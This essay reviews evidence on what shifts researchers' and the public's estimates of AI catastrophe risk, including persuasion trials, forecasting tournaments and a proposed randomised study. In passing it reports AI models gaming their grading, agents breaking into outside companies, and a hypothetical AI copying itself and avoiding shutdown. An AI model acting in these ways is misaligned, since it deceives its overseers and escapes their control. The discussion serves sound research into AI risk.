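Paul Christiano combined all three kinds of evidence in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, which Forbes Australia reported. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He argued that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. Cotra had made essentially the same argument in 2022, when it was mainly a prediction about an imaginary company. Christiano had been working on the problem since at least 2016, so his concern wasn't new. But his three-year timeline depends on how capable the systems have become, and he could now point to models that behave as the argument had predicted.

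No published survey can yet show how much the incidents affected researchers in general. LEAP's questions about catastrophe closed on 10 June, six weeks before OpenAI's announcement. If misbehaviour is an independent cause of concern, the next estimates should rise even among people who already expected rapid progress.

### Accepting rapid progress without expecting superintelligence

Some researchers take stronger systems seriously without being alarmed by them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than how fast the technology improves.

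Kapoor and colleagues chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to using it. In their view, many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics take only the potential seriously, and both groups imagine a superintelligence that overcomes every obstacle. Others see the obstacles clearly but want to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years, so they would ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

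They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and have begun to test it. In their view, AI has improved rapidly at tasks whose results a computer can easily check, but less at long, open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

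Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds less than it may appear. In April 2025, they had already written in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that calling AI normal did not mean understating its impact, since electricity and the internet were normal technologies too. By late 2026, they placed more emphasis on rapid progress and on how much institutions must change, but their main disagreement with people who fear superintelligence remained.

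Their position is a useful test of the capability explanation because they accept much of the evidence that alarmed the signers of the July letter but disagree about what happens next. Someone who expects organisations to absorb AI slowly will think there is time to notice problems and build defences, and so will estimate a lower conditional risk. More impressive models won't change that view unless they also show that the obstacles to adoption are weaker than expected.

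However, the obstacles may slow harm less than they slow benefits. A new drug needs approval before anyone can sell it, but the agents that broke into outside companies needed no approval. Kapoor and colleagues partly anticipate this point, since they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI and treat alignment as only one of many defences.

Other sceptics do not accept that today's systems will lead to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to build such a machine or whether it is possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. Klainerman accepts that AI can now solve important problems but doubts that it can invent new theories. He also points out that AlphaZero improved at chess within a framework that people had designed,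 and that other systems improve parts of their own software under human direction. In his view, neither example comes close to a system improving itself without help.

Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicted from AI's progress in mathematics that AI would surpass people in the field within a few years, including at proposing conjectures and definitions. Klainerman called the prediction irresponsible. They disagree about how far the results can be extrapolated, and more results of the same kind may not settle that.

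The philosopher Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. A sceptic can accept the claims about direction and still doubt that superintelligence is imminent. Yudkowsky expected disputes like these to continue until very near the end. He also expected the heads of major laboratories to keep dismissing the danger, but by the summer of 2026 Amodei had signed a letter about losing control of AI and Altman was talking to the White House about the need to slow down.

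## Trials in which people were given the arguments

Surveys and open letters can't easily separate the influence of arguments from that of new systems. Several studies took a more direct approach by giving people an argument and measuring the response. Most had no comparison group, and one measured how much people liked an argument, not how much it worried them. But they suggest how much an argument can influence different kinds of people.

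### Eight texts for machine learning researchers

In 2022 Gates, who had interviewed 97 researchers earlier that year, ran a pilot study with Collin Burns. They showed introductions to AI safety to 28 randomly selected authors from three leading machine learning conferences. Participants rated how much they liked each piece, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was, on scales from 1 to 7. From best to worst, the overall order was roughly:

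1. the opening posts of Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI*
2. a talk by Gates on what AI researchers think about AI
3. an essay by Sam Bowman on why language researchers should engage with safety
4. John Schulman's post on frequent arguments about alignment
5. Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*
6. a talk by Paul Christiano on alignment research
7. an essay by Cotra on why alignment could be hard with deep learning
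8. a talk by Carlsmith on power-seeking AI

Participants preferred technical pieces that machine learning researchers had written for their colleagues. They often complained that the texts were philosophical or speculative, focused on fears, and lacked empirical evidence.

This order is some evidence against the idea that the restatements persuaded people by fitting deep learning better. Cotra's essay was about deep learning, yet it scored lower than Russell's 2014 piece, which describes a machine with a utility function. Russell's reputation may explain the difference. A reader of the LessWrong version of the results, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, proposed repeating the test with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status seemed important but doubted they would have the resources to test it.

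The ratings also don't measure persuasion. Other readers pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention catastrophe, so people may have liked them because the posts claimed so little. A researcher could give the posts the highest rating and still think AI poses no danger. Gates and Burns didn't report participants' beliefs before and after reading.

### A randomised reading trial

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did measure beliefs both times. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", on a five-point scale. Each then read one randomly assigned text before rating the statements again:

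- Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning mainly about other technologies
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of rapid AI progress in the near future
- a Wired article about preventing the misuse of AI, which served as the control because it mentions neither AGI nor extinction

Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was not statistically significant. Readers found Russell's text the most plausible. Some objected strongly to extrapolating from trends, and one compared it to assuming that transistors would shrink forever.

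Field concluded that researchers hold settled worldviews that a short text cannot easily shift. That may be true, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.75 points, the standard error of the difference between one text and the control would be

0.75 × √(1 ÷ 22 + 1 ÷ 22) ≈ 0.23

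so the difference would have to exceed about 0.45 points to count as significant.

An earlier experiment suggests that the true effect could easily be smaller than that. In *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (2016), readers of the blog Slate Star Codex rated their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10 after reading persuasive essays. Their average rating was half a point higher than before, or about 0.2 points on Field's scale (0.5 × 4 ÷ 9). About two thirds didn't know who had written their essay, so the author's reputation can't explain much of the increase. The experiment also predates GPT-3, so arguments could raise concern somewhat even without modern language models. But blog readers who volunteer for such an experiment are not typical machine learning researchers.

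### Forecasters who argued for months

A long discussion might persuade people whom a short text would not. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022, superforecasters and experts in several fields estimated the risks from various threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another, with an incentive to share their best arguments. Yet the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%, about eight times as high.

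*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had substantially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. The paper suggests that people tend to look for evidence that confirms their beliefs when they don't expect events to prove them wrong soon. The strongest believers in AI risk also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

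One critic, the blogger Scott Alexander, suspected instead that many participants had never properly encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction, and that a few months of discussing it among dozens of other questions was not enough to absorb it.

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran a trial in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were mostly recommended by people who took the risk seriously. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours. The sceptics read background material and questioned AI risk experts, and members of the two groups held regular video calls in which they had to summarise each other's views.

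All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' estimates barely changed, and their mean and median moved in opposite directions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of those six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4. Only one clearly cited a point about the argument itself, which was how often other species had died out after humans appeared. The drop among the concerned participants was the largest change in the trial, and news rather than argument probably caused much of it.

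There was no control group of similar people who followed the news without taking part, so nobody can measure the effect of the discussions exactly. The groups were also small and chosen for their disagreement. Still, each group could describe the other's best arguments accurately, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

Opponents in other disputes do sometimes change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had worked on a joint project with their opponents reported a shift in someone's beliefs, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Many such projects produce new data, but no experiment in 2023 could settle what AI would do by 2100.

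### What the sceptics said would change their minds

The sceptics didn't doubt that AI would become very capable. They gave a median 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people's thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. If catastrophe requires AI of this kind, the final medians imply conditional risks of roughly

- sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.13%
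- concerned: 20% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 23%

so almost the whole disagreement was about what would happen once such AI existed. Timelines still mattered in another sense. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Over the next thousand years, the groups' median estimates of a severe harm from AI were much closer, at 40% and 30%.

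Rosenberg and colleagues then looked for cruxes, meaning events by 2030 that would change participants' estimates of the risk of catastrophe. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would become less worried if it did not.

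More generally, the sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but said they would respond to real demonstrations of the dangers those arguments predicted. Many ordinary advances in AI, and its near-term economic effects, would not have changed their minds much. For this group, that counts against the simple explanation that more capable systems cause more worry, because an impressive model that behaved well would have worried them little.

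Even the METR crux was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Part of the reason is mathematical. A person's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. In one illustration, a sceptic starts at 1% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some alarming event. If it happens the estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't the estimate falls to 0.41%:

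0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

A sceptic who starts at 0.1% can't consistently assign more than a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher. So the expected change may be small because the sceptic thinks the event is unlikely, even if the event would have a large effect.

These forecasters had also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the tournament's forecasts with later results. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to the progress AI made on four benchmarks, and experts had given it 24.6%. Superforecasters had also given a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. But participants who made more accurate short-term forecasts were neither more nor less worried about the long term, so the superforecasters' errors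 about benchmarks don't show that they were wrong about extinction.

Both groups also said they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this was probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests new information, though it could also reflect social pressure. Either way, a few people who respond to an event could influence many who would not have responded to it alone, much as Grace described in *Beyond Fire Alarms*.

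### General audiences

Machine learning researchers and superforecasters usually already have firm views, so people who know less about the subject might be easier to persuade. In August 2024, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* set out short versions of ten arguments, each with counterarguments. One argument is that people will build competent agents with the wrong goals, and another is that AI will be like a second, superior species. Others involve competition, dangerous tools and the speed of change.

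Readers of the LessWrong version of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* could vote on whether they found each argument compelling. In the comments, one person was surprised that the appeal to expert opinion was voted the least compelling. Others replied that experts had a poor record on AI, or that experts' opinions don't help an informed reader understand the problem. The voters had chosen to read a site where AI risk is a frequent topic, so their votes are weak evidence of what other people find compelling. One commenter wanted to know what probability of catastrophe each argument would justify on its own, which cannot be inferred from the votes.

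AI Impacts also put the arguments to members of the American public in four rounds. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes this as a small and scrappy poll without careful analysis. PulseAugur's computer-written summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, gives a total of about 570 participants. When counterarguments accompanied the arguments, more people lowered their estimate of existential risk than raised it. Without counterarguments, slightly more people raised it than lowered it, and the average rose by 1.3%. Whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons also affected their first estimate and how much they changed it.

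These figures are rough, but they show that an argument's effect depends on what else people read. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, because seeing any objection, even a weak one, might lower people's estimates.

The Harvard event of March 2026 came close to that format. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI might cause extinction. He then spent about 35 minutes answering objections from the moderator, Greg Kestin, before taking questions from the audience. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, the average estimate among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the event rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 who changed their estimate, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

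| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject. Newcomers changed their views most, which makes sense because they had the most to learn. The fall among the self-described experts came from only two people.

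The attendees had chosen to come and were already unusually worried, so the result doesn't show how the talk would affect a typical group. Half of the roughly 180 attendees are missing from the comparison. Forty completed only the first survey, and if unconvinced people were more likely to skip the second, the average change would be too high.

People who have just spent an hour with a persuasive speaker may give the answer they think the speaker wants, or may change their answer simply because they have thought about the question for longer. If half the audience had heard an equally engaging talk on another subject, as a control group, comparing the two halves would have removed some of these effects. Attendees also rated their prior familiarity only after the event, when those who had just learned a lot may have decided that they had known little before. The last survey took place the same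 evening, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

### Is familiarity linked to concern?

Field also asked participants how well they knew several terms from AI safety. 21% knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Participants who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Among those who knew the term scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are more capable than people, 15% thought people could always just turn a misbehaving AI off, compared with 41% of those who knew the term less well.

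Field suggested that some scepticism might come from unfamiliarity with the research. But concern could also cause familiarity, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. A worried supervisor or group of friends could also lead someone both to worry and to read the research.

The mixture of people in the sample is another possible cause. Safety researchers made up about 9% of those who stated their occupation, and they know the terms because of their work. They were also much more worried, scoring about 1.7 points lower than the others on the statement that risks are overstated. Suppose they scored 2.5 points higher on familiarity, and that familiarity scores had a standard deviation of 1.35. Even if reading made no difference within either group, the correlation across the whole sample would be about

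0.09 × 0.91 × 2.5 × (−1.7) ÷ (1.35 × 1.19) ≈ −0.22

where 1.19 is the standard deviation of answers to the statement. The familiarity figures are guesses, but they show that a handful of safety researchers could produce nearly the entire link.

People can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. Most of Field's participants barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but just over half agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is much of what the term means.

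The 2023 AI Impacts survey is compatible with Field's result, even though respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. The survey did not ask about Field's terms, and someone can think a great deal about such machines without reading the safety literature. Two groups with the same median can also differ in the rest of their answers.

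An overall median of 5% doesn't show that thinking about the subject has no effect. Suppose 100 researchers have thought little about it, and 30 of them answer 1%, 40 answer 5% and 30 answer 10%. Their median is 5%. Another 50 have thought about it a lot, and 15 of them answer 1%, 9 answer 5% and 26 answer 20%. Their median is 20%, but the median of all 150 is still 5%.

Before the Harvard event, audience members who knew the arguments well gave about the same estimates as those who didn't. Since everyone had chosen to attend, the ones who didn't know the arguments were probably more worried than such people usually are, which could have hidden a link between familiarity and worry that exists in the wider population.

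### How far arguments go, and when they matter

In these trials, arguments moved newcomers more than people with established views, but the changes were usually small. The largest, 12 points among the Harvard newcomers, came from the study with the most self-selected audience and no control group. The sceptical forecasters hardly moved despite spending far longer on the subject. Differences in starting beliefs can explain this pattern. Someone with no considered opinion can form one in an evening, whereas a forecaster who distrusts long chains of reasoning has a reason to discount every further argument of that kind.

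There is very little evidence about whether the changes last. When Gates followed up with machine learning researchers months after interviewing them, half reported a lasting effect, but neither Field nor the Harvard study followed up. An effect could also appear late. Bengio read Russell's book years before ChatGPT alarmed him, and a test the week after he finished the book would probably have shown no effect.

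Arguments might therefore matter mainly by changing how people interpret later events. If a model copied its files to another computer, a programmer who knew the instrumental convergence thesis would recognise behaviour that the thesis predicts, where others might see an ordinary bug. The sceptics in the 2023 project had learned to explain the arguments and had named the kind of event that would make them take the arguments more seriously. If they do respond to such an event, the eight weeks of discussion will have had an effect that the final survey could not detect.

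A reader who discussed Gates and Burns's results similarly proposed that texts like Steinhardt's might get researchers thinking about related problems, and so make them more receptive to arguments about catastrophe months later. The idea is plausible, but none of these trials tested it. Supporters could also easily use it to excuse any argument that fails, by saying that the effect will come later.

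### A trial that could separate the explanations

A decisive trial would randomly assign researchers to read an argument about AI risk, use a new AI system, do both, or do neither. Those not given the argument would read an unrelated text of the same length, and those not given the new system would use a familiar one for the same amount of time. Everyone would report a timeline, a conditional risk and the risk by a specific date, both before the trial and six months after it.

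The system would have to surprise people who use chatbots every day, so an AI company would need to provide an unreleased model. Participants should first predict what the model can do, and their errors would show whether it surprised them.

Half of each group could also learn how many of their colleagues are privately worried, to test whether people were only waiting for company before speaking out. The explanations then make different predictions:

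| Explanation | Argument only | New system only | Argument and system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better arguments | Conditional risk rises. | Little change | About the same as with the argument only |
| Capability shock | Little change | Timelines shorten, and the risk by the chosen date rises. | About the same as with the system only |
| Both needed | Small rise at most | Small rise at most | A rise clearly larger than the other two combined |
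| Disclosure | Little change in private estimates | Little change in private estimates | Little change in private estimates, but in every group people become more willing to speak publicly if they learn that colleagues are worried |

To test whether both are needed, the researchers would compare how much the argument adds with and without the new system:

extra effect = (both − system only) − (argument only − neither)

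A positive result would mean that the argument has more influence on people who have just seen the new system. Detecting it would take a large trial, because the calculation combines the random variation from all four groups. If *s* is the standard deviation of individual changes and *d* is the extra effect, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of finding it, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

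*n* ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² ÷ *d*²

If *s* is 10 percentage points and *d* is 2, that gives 784 people per group, or 3,136 in total, which is more than the 2,778 researchers who answered the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Detecting an average effect of 2 points from the argument alone would require only a quarter of that total, or 784 people.

A trial with more groups could test whether a deep-learning restatement works better than Russell's original, whether a famous author's name adds anything, and whether a system that misbehaves is more alarming than one that is merely capable. Each added group would require even more participants.

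A cheaper design would use events that will happen anyway. A research group that already surveys the same people repeatedly could give a random half of them a good statement of the argument and the rest an unrelated text, then survey everyone again after the next surprising release or serious incident. If arguments prepare people to interpret events, the half who read the argument should raise their estimates more after the event, even if both halves gave the same answers just before it. The main difficulty is that newspapers would probably explain the argument to everyone as soon as the event happened, which would shrink the difference between the halves and could hide a real effect.
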